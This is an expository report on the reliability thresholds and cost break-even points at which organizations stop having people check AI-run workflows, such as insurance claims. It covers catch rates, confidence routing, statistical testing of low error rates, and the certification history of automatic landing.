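# Reliability thresholds at which organizations remove humans from AI-run workflows

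## What it means to remove the human from a workflow

An AI-run workflow is a sequence of work steps that an AI system carries out, with or without people checking it. Insurers use such workflows to settle claims, and software firms use them to write and test code. Organizations usually start by having a person check the output before it takes effect, and many later reduce or stop these checks. Removing the human means removing the check, though the person may stay employed and do something else. This saves time and money, but it often removes the last chance to stop a mistake before it reaches a customer or a patient. It therefore matters both when removing the check is justified and when organizations actually do it.

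### The stages, at a claims desk

Suppose a pet insurer receives a €240 vet invoice for a dog that swallowed a sock. At first, a claims handler decides whether the policy covers the treatment and how much to pay.

Then the insurer brings in an AI system, and the handler approves every case. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from Allianz, describes such a desk in Australia, where households claim for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI agents, each a program with one narrow job, check the coverage, compare the claim with weather records, look for fraud and calculate a payout, among other tasks. The last agent writes a summary, and a claims professional makes the payment decision. A claim reaches human review less than five minutes after filing. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," according to Maria Janssen of Allianz Services.

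At the next stage the handler sees only flagged cases. In German pet insurance, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software reads the invoice, AI models compare fields such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and uncertain cases go to people. In 2025 the system processed 49.7% of claims with no person involved. According to the same account, the Australian desk escalates potential rejections to experienced handlers, but the account does not mention approvals. This is consistent with handlers there moving from approving every claim to seeing only flagged ones, but it does not establish that they did.

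At a later stage, the handler audits a random sample of claims after the insurer has paid them. These audits measure how well the system performs but do little for any one customer. At the last stage, nobody reviews the claims, and the insurer learns of a mistake only if a customer complains.

Engineers have used such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver, whom the agent consults only in specified risky situations, is roughly the handler who sees flagged cases. The observer can still monitor the agent, so a desk where nobody looks at the work is beyond the scale's last level.

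Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on simple, well-scoped tasks. The stage a desk has reached is therefore poor evidence of how good its system is.

### What one would measure there

Suppose the desk handles 10,000 claims a month and the system gets 500 of them wrong (these numbers are invented). The system's *error rate*, p, is 5%. If handlers must approve every decision and they stop 300 of the 500 errors, their *catch rate*, d, is 60%. The other 200 wrong decisions take effect, which is p(1 − d), or 2% of all claims.

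Whether a 5% error rate is bad depends on the *human baseline*, the error rate of people doing the same work, which few firms know. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test at an insurance company. Claims adjusters who assessed identical claims set payouts that differed by a median of 43%, and underwriters pricing identical policies differed by a median of 55%. When the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%. Disagreement is not quite the same as error, but when two adjusters differ by 43% on the same claim, at least one of them is far from the correct payout.

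Those figures measure *consistency*, which for a machine means that the same input gives the same result on repeated runs. A system can be consistent and wrong. If it refuses every invoice with an American-style date, an engineer can find the fault and repair it once, but a fault that makes it pay an invoice on Monday and refuse the same invoice on Tuesday is much harder to find and repair.

*Failure visibility* is the chance that someone notices an error in time to correct it. An insurer that relies on customer complaints will learn about underpayments but very little about overpayments, because customers who receive €100 too much mostly don't complain. Removing a check lowers failure visibility unless something else raises it, such as the dashboards on which Allianz compares AI output with actual claim outcomes.

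The dispute depends on the difference between capability and reliability. *Capability* is the hardest task a system can do at least some of the time, such as untangling a twelve-page hospital bill with a pre-existing condition mentioned on page nine. *Reliability* is how dependably the system does a task it is able to do, across repeated runs and changed conditions. For example, a reliable system handles the €240 invoice correctly every time, even when the customer photographed it in a dark kitchen. A well-known capability measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a system succeeds half the time. In January 2026, one of its main creators warned that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than that. He wrote that some tasks, where reliability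 is critical and checking is hard, need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

### Why two systems with 95% accuracy differ

Two systems could each make 500 errors in 10,000 of the pet claims. One reads printed invoices perfectly but misreads every handwritten one, and 5% of the invoices are handwritten. The other can make an error on any claim, and nothing in the invoice or the system's behaviour shows which claims are wrong.

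The insurer can send all 500 claims with handwritten invoices to people. If they get 4% of these wrong, 20 errors remain in the month, and handlers have read one claim in twenty. If handlers instead read 500 random claims from the system with scattered errors, they make 20 mistakes of their own and the machine leaves about 475 among the 9,500 they didn't read, for a total of about 495. To do much better, people would have to read nearly every claim, so the desk would again be approving almost every case. A sample audit would show the same 5% error rate for both systems, so the auditor would have to check what the errors had in common to tell them apart.

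Real systems fall between these two, and designers try to push them towards the recognizable end by having the system estimate its own uncertainty. In *selective prediction*, which *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examines for clinicians, the system withholds its answer on cases where it is likely to mislead and asks the person to decide alone. The difficulty is in identifying those cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tried a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its two most probable options were far apart in probability and otherwise kept the person's. The rule scored highest of the methods compared, but it reused earlier participants' answers and so serves only as a benchmark. The same paper notes that a model can be confidently wrong, in which case its uncertainty gives no warning, and this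 is the limit that matters for a claims desk.

### The claim, and what else might explain removal

This report tests the claim that reliability, more than peak skill, determines when organizations remove people from a workflow. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make one of the clearest cases for it in their essay *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*. They argue that reliability lags capability and will hold back deployment unless developers work on it separately. In their view, a tool can be less reliable if someone reviews its output than if it runs unattended. Their definition of reliability covers consistency, robustness to changed conditions, whether a system can tell when it is likely to fail, and whether its failures cause only limited damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the research paper behind the essay, defines formal metrics for these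 properties.

They also consider two ways they could be wrong. First, accuracy might become so high that how a system fails no longer matters. For high-stakes autonomous work, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999%, which at the claims desk would mean between ten errors a month and one every ten months. Second, reliability might already be improving fast enough, since a linear extrapolation of their own data reached 100% within three years. They doubt that extrapolation because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their accuracy range, like METR's 98%, is an informed judgment about what should be enough. It was not derived from the records of organizations that had removed people.

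The idea that deployers wait for reliability before removing humans can be read as advice about what they should do or as a description of what they do. A firm that dismisses its reviewers while the system is still erratic is evidence against the description but not against the advice. The description would gain support if a claims desk kept its handlers while the system mastered harder and harder claims, then let them go once its failures on ordinary claims became rare or recognizable, with costs and law unchanged.

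*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical result that points the other way. In its model, AI above a certain level of *capability* does better alone than either an unaided person or a person with AI help. This happens because of correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it repeats what they already know. If people combined the information perfectly, removing them would never be optimal. But capability in this type of model looks closer to average accuracy than to the hardest task a system can sometimes do, so the result is weaker counterevidence than its wording suggests.

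Cost may decide when an organization removes the human. An insurer may stop checking because checking costs more than it saves, and the error rate at which that happens, the break-even error rate, shifts with wages and the size of a typical mistake. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists both reliability and the cost of a decision's consequences among the criteria for how far to automate. Lemonade, an American insurer, reported to shareholders that its cost per pet claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, which shows how much money is at stake but not the error rates. If cost decides, then of two desks with equally reliable systems, the one with higher-paid reviewers or less expensive mistakes should drop the check earlier. Allianz's choice to start with spoiled food fits this, since 95% of those claims are for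 AUD 500 or less.

The law can determine whether a human may be removed from a workflow, regardless of the error rate. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, legal provisions and explicit consent. Thomas Helbing notes in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that a purely formal human confirmation does not count as human involvement. German law also lets a machine alone decide a claim under an insurance contract if it grants the customer's request, according to activeMind.legal's translation, *§ 37 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. The German desk may therefore pay the €240 automatically, but a refusal needs some other legal ground, whether the error rate is 5% or 0.005%. GDV, the German insurers' association,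 calls the European exceptions too restrictive for mass-market business, which suggests that they constrain its members.

Florida nearly went further with *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), which would have required a qualified human professional to make every decision to deny or reduce a claim, after analysing the facts independently of the AI. FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* records that the bill passed the House on 5 March 2026 and died in a Senate committee eight days later. If law or liability determines when humans are removed, the same system will probably be at different stages in different jurisdictions, and organizations will probably remove people soon after a rule changes.

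Labour bargaining could keep handlers in place long after the system outperforms them, or lead to their removal sooner if a union loses a dispute. If handlers leave after an agreement expires or a strike ends, with no change in the system's record, that would suggest bargaining determined the timing.

Pressure from competitors is another possible reason for removing humans. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector of N identical firms that replace workers with AI. Each automated task saves the firm an amount s but destroys an amount ℓ of demand, because displaced workers spend less. The firm keeps all of s and bears only ℓ/N of the loss. If k measures how quickly further tasks get harder to automate, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the share that would be best for them jointly is (s − ℓ)/k. In an illustrative case where AI costs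 30% of the wage and there are many competitors, firms automate at twice the jointly optimal rate. No voluntary pact among them holds, because each firm gains by breaking it. The model concerns jobs rather than checks, but it shows how competition can lead firms to remove people even when errors play no part, since in its basic version a task yields the same output whoever does it. Evidence for this explanation would be removals that come in waves after a competitor moves, at widely differing error rates, and fewer removals in monopolies.

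Lastly, the errors may harm people outside the firm. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the falling cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, which stays high because it takes human time. They argue that where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable, it becomes rational for a firm to deploy unverified systems, because it takes the gains while outsiders share the risk. An insurer that behaved this way would guard against overpayments, which are its own loss, and let wrongful refusals through. Allianz says it does the reverse in Australia, where it sends refusals to people. Concern for its reputation may explain this, but one insurer's account of itself is weak evidence either way.

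### What each kind of evidence can show

Cost models give the error rate at which a firm minimizing its own costs would stop checking the AI's work. They cannot show that any firm decides this way, and using them requires measuring the share of errors that checking catches.

An insurer can use statistics to calculate how many error-free cases it must see before concluding that the error rate is below a given level. The calculation holds only if next year's claims resemble last year's.

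In a laboratory, researchers can compare capability and reliability on the same tasks, which is hardly possible at a working claims desk. But laboratory measurement is difficult at the success rates that matter most. A METR author estimates that measuring time horizons at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

Experiments can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. But the participants have seldom spent years approving claims that are nearly always right.

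The history of automation includes complete cases, from the introduction of the first machine to the removal of the last worker, and shows the roles that unions, regulators and competitors played. Engineers could predict most of the ways those older machines would fail, so any threshold drawn from that history applies only imperfectly to AI.

Records of deployed systems show what organizations do in practice, but they often omit the error rate. For example, Allianz's 49.7% is the share of claims processed without a person, and Lemonade's $14 is a cost.

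A single case report is enough to show that organizations sometimes remove humans before the AI is reliable, but such reports can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because cases tend to reach the press when something has gone wrong.

Scenario arguments describe how the removal of humans might spread from one workflow to a whole economy, which makes clear the assumptions about reliability behind them. Because they are not observations, they can support a forecast only as far as other evidence supports those assumptions.

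## The error rate at which review stops paying

Checking a claim is worth paying for only if the errors it stops would cost more than the check. Suppose the system makes errors at rate p, handlers catch a fraction d of them, each error that takes effect costs the insurer L, and each check costs c. Without checks, the insurer loses p·L per claim on average. With checks, it pays c per claim and still loses an average of p(1 − d)L to errors the handlers miss. Checking therefore prevents an average loss of p·d·L per claim, which equals the cost of the check when the error rate is c/(d·L). Below that rate, checking costs more than it saves.

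Suppose a check costs $2, an uncaught error costs $500 and handlers catch 80% of errors (these numbers are invented). The break-even error rate is 2/(0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. If the system gets 1% of claims wrong, each check prevents $4 in losses on average, and the insurer should keep it. If the system gets 0.2% wrong, each check prevents only 80 cents in losses, less than it costs. Learning to handle harder claims, such as twelve-page hospital bills, brings the system closer to the threshold only if it also makes fewer errors on the claims the desk receives.

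The insurer could also do without the machine. Suppose a handler who settles a claim alone costs $10 and gets 2% wrong, which comes to 10 + 0.02 × 500, or $20 per claim. The average cost per claim then depends on the system's error rate and on how good the reviewer is:

| System's error rate | System alone | With a reviewer who catches 80% | With a reviewer who catches 13.6% | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
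| 0.2% | $1.00 | $2.20 | $2.86 | $20 |
| 1% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $6.32 | $20 |
| 3% | $15.00 | $5.00 | $14.96 | $20 |
| 5% | $25.00 | $7.00 | $23.60 | $20 |
| 20% | $100.00 | $22.00 | $88.40 | $20 |

Using the system with the better reviewer is the cheapest arrangement at error rates between 0.5% and 18%. With the worse reviewer, that range shrinks to about 2.9% to 4.2%. So if the system's error rate is 2%, an insurer should keep its reviewers if they are good and let the system run alone if they are poor. Catch rates vary widely in experiments, so a firm could plausibly reach its break-even point because its reviewers got worse.

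*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows a similar dependence on the reviewer in a simulated system that flags suspect cases in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, for people to correct. When the simulated reviewers corrected all the real errors among the flagged cases, this kind of review brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. When they corrected 60%, it brought 17. It also brought 17 when the reviewers corrected 80% but the AI flagged only 60% of the detectable errors. The two rates multiply because an error gets fixed only if the AI flags it and a reviewer then corrects it.

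### What an error costs, and whom it costs

The $500 figure is right only if every uncaught error does its full damage. If 90% of them instead surface later, because a customer complains or the accounts don't balance, and cost $20 each to fix, the average loss is 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $500, or $68. The break-even error rate then rises from 0.5% to 3.7%. Making errors easier to notice can therefore justify removing the check even if the system makes as many errors as before.

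Customers seldom report overpayments, so wrongful refusals are cheaper for an insurer to correct. On cost alone, an insurer would stop checking refusals before it stopped checking approvals. But Allianz's Australian claims desk sends potential refusals to people, so something besides cost must influence that decision.

L counts only the insurer's own loss, which can be much smaller than the total damage. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of an error as the amount the organization using the system would pay to avoid one mistake. If customers bear nine-tenths of the damage, L falls to $50 and the break-even error rate rises to 5%. At a 4% error rate, the insurer would then save money by removing its handlers, although each $2 check prevents $16 of damage on average. Catalini and colleagues derive the general result that a firm puts less effort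 into verification as its share of the damage shrinks, and none if it bears no damage. They propose strict liability and mandatory insurance, which raise L and so lower the error rate at which the firm drops the check. Some public agencies have instead shifted losses onto the people they serve.

Zellinger and Thomson's estimate for medical diagnosis shows how large the gap can be. They round the mean malpractice payout of $485,348 to $500,000. Two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error, a doctor faces about one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, and about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. About one error in 1,500 therefore leads to a suit, so the average cost of an error is about $333. In the same passage, they also put this cost at about $1,000. If a second reading cost $20 and caught 80% of errors, it would break even at an error rate of 7.5% using the lower figure and 2.5% using the higher one.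 Neither figure includes the harm to patients who never sue.

Delay adds to the cost of checking. Zellinger and Thomson suggest pricing it at perhaps $1 a minute for hospital note-taking. If a claim waits three minutes for a handler at that price, the check costs $5 instead of $2 and the break-even error rate rises to 1.25%. Waits grow as reviewers near full capacity, so an organization has more reason to drop the check at a busy desk than at a quiet one using the same system.

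Rare, very large losses also distort the calculation. An average loss of $500 per error could come from 999 errors that cost $100 each and one that costs $400,000. An insurer that handles 10,000 claims a month at a 0.5% error rate makes 50 errors a month, so it makes a $400,000 error about once every 20 months. If it sees none in the first year, which is more likely than not, it would estimate L at $100 and put the break-even error rate at 2.5%, five times too high. Continuing to review large payouts is a partial remedy, because the insurer knows the size of a payout before it knows whether the payout is wrong.

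### Repeated errors

The formula treats each claim as a separate event. An average error rate of 0.5% could mean 50 scattered errors a month, or no errors for more than sixteen years and then a month in which a faulty update makes all 10,000 claims wrong. The average loss is the same, but in the second case the full $5 million is lost in one month.

Checking every claim is an inefficient way to catch a fault that affects all of them, because a handler who checks 50 a month will almost certainly find it. Even a handler who catches only 13.6% of errors has less than a 0.1% chance of missing it in all 50. Those 50 checks cost $100, compared with $20,000 for checking every claim. The 0.1% figure assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice the fault. If the wrong payouts look plausible, the handler may miss all 50 for the same reason.

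The same problem affects AI reviewers, which are tempting because they make c very small. Catalini and colleagues warn that when the checker and the system it checks share blind spots, the share of work that seems verified goes up while errors still get through. d is the share of *this system's* errors that the checker catches, so a checker that is 95% accurate in general may have a much lower d if it makes mistakes on the same claims as the system.

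### Long chains and linked tasks

Many AI-run workflows have dozens of steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a 70-step workflow succeeds only about 49% of the time (0.99^70). For the workflow to fail only 0.5% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 14,000 attempts.

Both assumptions are doubtful. In a commentary on AI agents, TinyFish objects that steps differ in their success rates and do not fail independently. It cites a synthesis of 27 papers proposing that agents seldom recover from an early mistake, and concludes that long runs fail more often than the multiplication predicts. But the 0.49 already counts a run as lost at its first error, so poor recovery alone would not lower it. The figure is too high if steps get harder as a run goes on, and too low if failures cluster in a few runs or the agent corrects some of its errors.

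A firm must also decide where in a workflow to put its checks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a workflow in which AI performs a chain of steps and a person verifies only the last output. If the output is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. A longer chain saves human time because one check covers more steps, but more attempts fail.

In one example, the AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm judges each step separately, it gives the first two to a person, and the work takes 35.4 units of human time. If it gives all three to the AI and checks only the final result, the work takes 15.6 units. The firm therefore gives the AI even the step with a 30% success rate, because stopping to do that step by hand would take more human time than the extra failed attempts.

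This challenges the idea that an AI's reliability at a task decides when people stop doing or checking it. But the example assumes that the reviewer recognizes every failure from the final output. The chain succeeds in only about 26% of attempts, so if the reviewer caught 80% of the failures, more than a third of the accepted outputs would be wrong. Removing the check on an unreliable step is therefore safe only if the final check is very good.

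The model also predicts that steady improvement in AI has little effect on a firm's workflow for a long time and then changes it all at once. In a two-step version, the firm uses no AI until the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5. From there to about 0.92, it gives the AI the easier step and checks the result. Above 0.92, it gives the AI both steps and checks once at the end. Demirer and colleagues find some support in data on occupations and business processes, where the steps that AI performs are adjacent more often than chance would produce. Those data do not include error rates, so they cannot show that reliability caused the grouping.

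Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In their model, the quality of a job is the product of the qualities of its tasks, so one badly done task lowers the value of the others. When a machine takes over one task, the worker, whose time is fixed, can spend more of it on the remaining tasks and do them better. The gain from automating one task therefore depends on which others the firm has already automated, and firms may automate tasks in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and has more time for difficult diagnoses.

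If checking is one of the tasks that remain, this mechanism should raise the catch rate, since reviewers have more time for each case. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, describes an effect that could work against it. Doing a task can make a worker better at related tasks, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, to stay good at the ones it can't. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little output, and automating the rest adds more. A firm that follows this logic would keep its people involved longer than the break-even formula suggests, then remove them from the whole group at once.

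### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

So far the insurer has checked every claim or none, but error rates may differ widely between claims. Suppose a system gets 1% of 10,000 claims wrong, but 9,000 of the claims are easy, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 1,000 are hard, with an error rate of 8.2%. With no checks, the errors cost $50,000. Including the cost of the remaining errors, checking every claim costs $30,000 and checking only the hard ones costs $19,200. The insurer should therefore stop checking the easy claims, even though the average error rate is twice the break-even rate.

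To do this, the insurer needs the system to identify the hard claims. In *confidence routing*, a form of selective prediction, a person sees only the answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold. If the stated confidence is accurate, the same formula gives the threshold. With a $2 check and a $500 loss, a handler should see any claim that the system has more than a 0.5% chance of getting wrong.

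*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a stricter version for single fields in financial documents. In its model, reviewers leave a fixed probability of error, however accurate the system was on that field. If this residual error is 1%, the $2 check pays only when the system's error probability is above 1.4%. When the system is more accurate than its reviewer, checking makes the result both worse and more expensive. The paper also concludes that one confidence threshold is not generally best for all fields, because their errors have different consequences.

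Reviewers also have limited time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if a firm can check only k cases, it should check the k with the largest expected saving. Each extra check then saves no more than the one before, so the last few reviewers at a desk are the easiest to justify removing. Overall accuracy improves only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the cases the system hands over.

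Ahuja (2026, *The Checking Problem*) measured how much work such routing saves. He ran six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting fields and reconciling balances, on four AI models, and calculated what share of the output a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1%. When the system stated no confidence, a person had to check everything because there was no basis for skipping anything. When the system had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. Ahuja set the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, as a firm would have to do. Most of his documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so savings in practice may be smaller.

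The plain system was slightly more accurate, at 96.2% against 94.8%, but needed twice as much checking. This supports the view that knowing when a system is wrong can matter more than a point or two of accuracy. But accuracy was a factor in 22 of the 25 cases in which a setup passed a one-off demonstration and failed Ahuja's stricter test for production use. Confidence was also less useful for some tasks than others. In summarizing long documents, it separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.520, where 0.5 means no information, so a firm that used it to choose which summaries to review would be choosing almost at random.

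Some systems run several models in sequence, with a small, cheap one passing hard questions to a larger one. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) lets the earlier models decline a question instead of always passing it on. In a workflow that includes people, a declined question would go to a person. Across six benchmarks, systems declined 4.1% more often on average, while cost fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%. This works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so the small one can predict when the large one will also fail. This overlap makes AI a weak checker of other AI, but it also makes AI useful for deciding which questions to give to people.

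### When the catch rate moves

The formula treats d as a fixed property of the reviewer, but reviewers choose how carefully to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend checking an AI draft. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, and an error that goes out results in ten hours of lost time. Checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. If 10% are defective, the worker should check for about 12 minutes, and if 1% are, for less than one minute. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. As the system improves, the worker therefore spends less time checking, but the error rate in finished work stays the same until the system crosses the threshold and checking stops. An organization that tracked only that error rate would not see the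 threshold approaching.

The result assumes that the worker knows the true error rate. A worker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the later damage is included. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told it the drafter's true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, switching from almost nothing to almost everything near the point where the costs in its instructions broke even. When he told it a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. These were AI reviewers with stated costs, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave.

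Reviewers also weigh their own effort and risk, which may differ from their employer's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review becomes the rational choice even for someone who means to be careful. A handler who never hears about missed errors has almost no reason to look for them, whether the insurer loses $50 or $500 on each. The insurer may still pay $2 for every check while the catch rate falls towards zero.

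The formula is also hard to apply where errors take years to show. Such errors do more damage before anyone repairs them, which raises L and favours checking, but Catalini and colleagues argue that they are also more expensive to check. In their model, the cost of verification is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to emerge, divided by the expert's experience. A reviewer can compare a vet invoice with a policy in minutes, but nobody can tell by reading a ten-year investment plan whether it will work. For such a plan, c is high and d is low, and a firm may conclude that checking doesn't pay even at an error rate that would be unacceptable at a claims desk. Hiring better experts may not help, because their wages can rise faster than their checking speed.

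Finally, the insurer has to know the error rate, p. It learns p mostly from the corrections its handlers make, so once it removes the handlers it can no longer tell whether p is still below the threshold. A check that costs $2 and saves $1.50 may still be worth making on some claims for the information it provides. The break-even formula leaves out that value because it assumes the error rate is known and constant.

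## How much testing shows that a threshold has been met

Suppose the break-even error rate at the claims desk is 0.5%, and the system has just settled 100 claims in a row correctly. This is weak evidence that it meets the threshold, because a system that gets 1% of claims wrong would do the same 37% of the time. The insurer needs an error-free run long enough that a system with an error rate above 0.5% would rarely produce it.

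If a system has an independent probability p of getting each case wrong, it gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. By the *rule of three*, n independent cases without a failure therefore give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n, meaning that a system with a higher error rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

Showing an error rate below 0.5% therefore takes 600 clean claims, about two days' work at a desk that handles 10,000 a month. Showing the 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues proposed for high-stakes autonomous work would take 3,000 to 300,000 clean claims, and 300,000 claims is 30 months of work at the same desk. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* presents as a model, is one per billion flight hours. One machine would need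 three billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years, to show that it meets that target.

### When the system makes some errors

A clean run is a harsh test of a good system. One with an error rate of 0.25%, half of what the insurer requires, would still make at least one error in 600 claims 78% of the time. The insurer can allow a few errors if it tests more claims:

| Errors allowed | Claims needed to show an error rate below 0.5% | Chance that a system with a 0.25% error rate passes |
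|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 22% |
| 1 | 950 | 31% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 39% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 3,390 | 77% |

The insurer has to choose the row before testing starts. If it instead begins a new run of 600 after every error, a system whose error rate stays at 0.5% passes one run in 20 on average, and is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 runs.

Testing takes much longer when the system is only slightly better than the human baseline. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles (a round number). By the rule of three, 300 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that driverless cars are no worse. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in six years. But cars that are 20% safer than people would probably have two or three fatal crashes over that distance. It would take about seven billion miles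 to show the difference, in which they would have about 56 fatal crashes and human drivers about 70. The same fleet would need 140 years to drive that far. Developers can count more common events instead, such as crashes with injuries, but then they have to assume that deaths fall in proportion.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, worked through this problem for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The requirement they considered was one failure per billion ten-hour flights. If a system failed at that rate, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

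Fixing bugs as they turn up does not shorten testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after engineers had removed one bug to under 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The trend might not continue, and no feasible test could show whether it would.

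Another approach is for separate teams to write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once per million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people who solve the same problem tend to find the same parts hard. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

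Testing also cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the engineers might assume independence and calculate a joint failure rate of three per 100 million hours. The true rate would be over 300 times higher.

Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. It adds that engineers who merely follow a standard that doesn't require a number may miss chances to reduce risk.

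By Butler and Finelli's figures, testing is feasible when software receives inputs rarely and each test is quick. Flight-control software takes in ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 36,000 chances to fail in an hour of flight. A system with the same reliability requirement that received one input a day, and took a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Claims software is closer to the second system, and an insurer can run thousands of copies at once. However, Butler and Finelli point out that the tester must also determine whether each answer is right, which can take far longer than producing it. At a claims desk a person has to do that, so testing can go only as fast as people can supply correct answers.

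### How automatic landing met a threshold of one in ten million

The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a British government group, demonstrated a fully automatic landing system in July 1950. By October 1958 the unit had made over 2,000 automatic landings, and in 1959 its head, John Charnley, said the system landed aircraft much more precisely than pilots did. But the system was not approved for commercial use until 1964. The early version had a single set of equipment, so nothing could take over if a part failed during a landing.

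Automatic landing had to meet a standard of no more than one accident in ten million landings. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, automatic landing made numerical probability targets central to aircraft certification. The accompanying rules took longer to write. Mayes, of the autopilot maker Smiths Industries, explained in *Autolanding and Safety* that they were still technical notes and working drafts because the British Air Registration Board did not want to devise arbitrary regulations for something so new. The American authorities at first preferred to give the pilot better aids and keep him flying the landing. In 1961 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent an aircraft to Britain to have the system installed, and after testing it came to support full automation.

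Nobody could have shown by trial that automatic landing had an accident rate below one in ten million. That would take 30 million landings without an accident, and 2,000 show only that the rate is below one in 667. By 1980 the Trident, VC10 and Concorde had made about 55,000 automatic landings in service. Even if none of those ended in an accident, they would show only that the rate was below one in 18,000.

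Engineers closed part of the gap with redundancy. The Trident had three channels with no shared parts, and the system disconnected any channel that disagreed with the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel fails at most once in 10,000 landings. If failures are independent, two channels fail on the same landing about three times in 100 million, which is within the target. Engineers then need to test only the single-channel claim, which takes 30,000 trials without a failure. Three channels working together supply that many in 10,000 landings. Independence is plausible for hardware because separate boxes with separate power supplies rarely wear out at the same moment. A design mistake shared by all three channels would make the calculation invalid.

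They also divided the target among an aircraft's possible catastrophic failures. *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, quotes the reasoning from a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye. If an aircraft has 100 such failures and each occurs at most once per billion hours, the total risk is at most one in ten million per hour. Analysts can then assess each failure separately.

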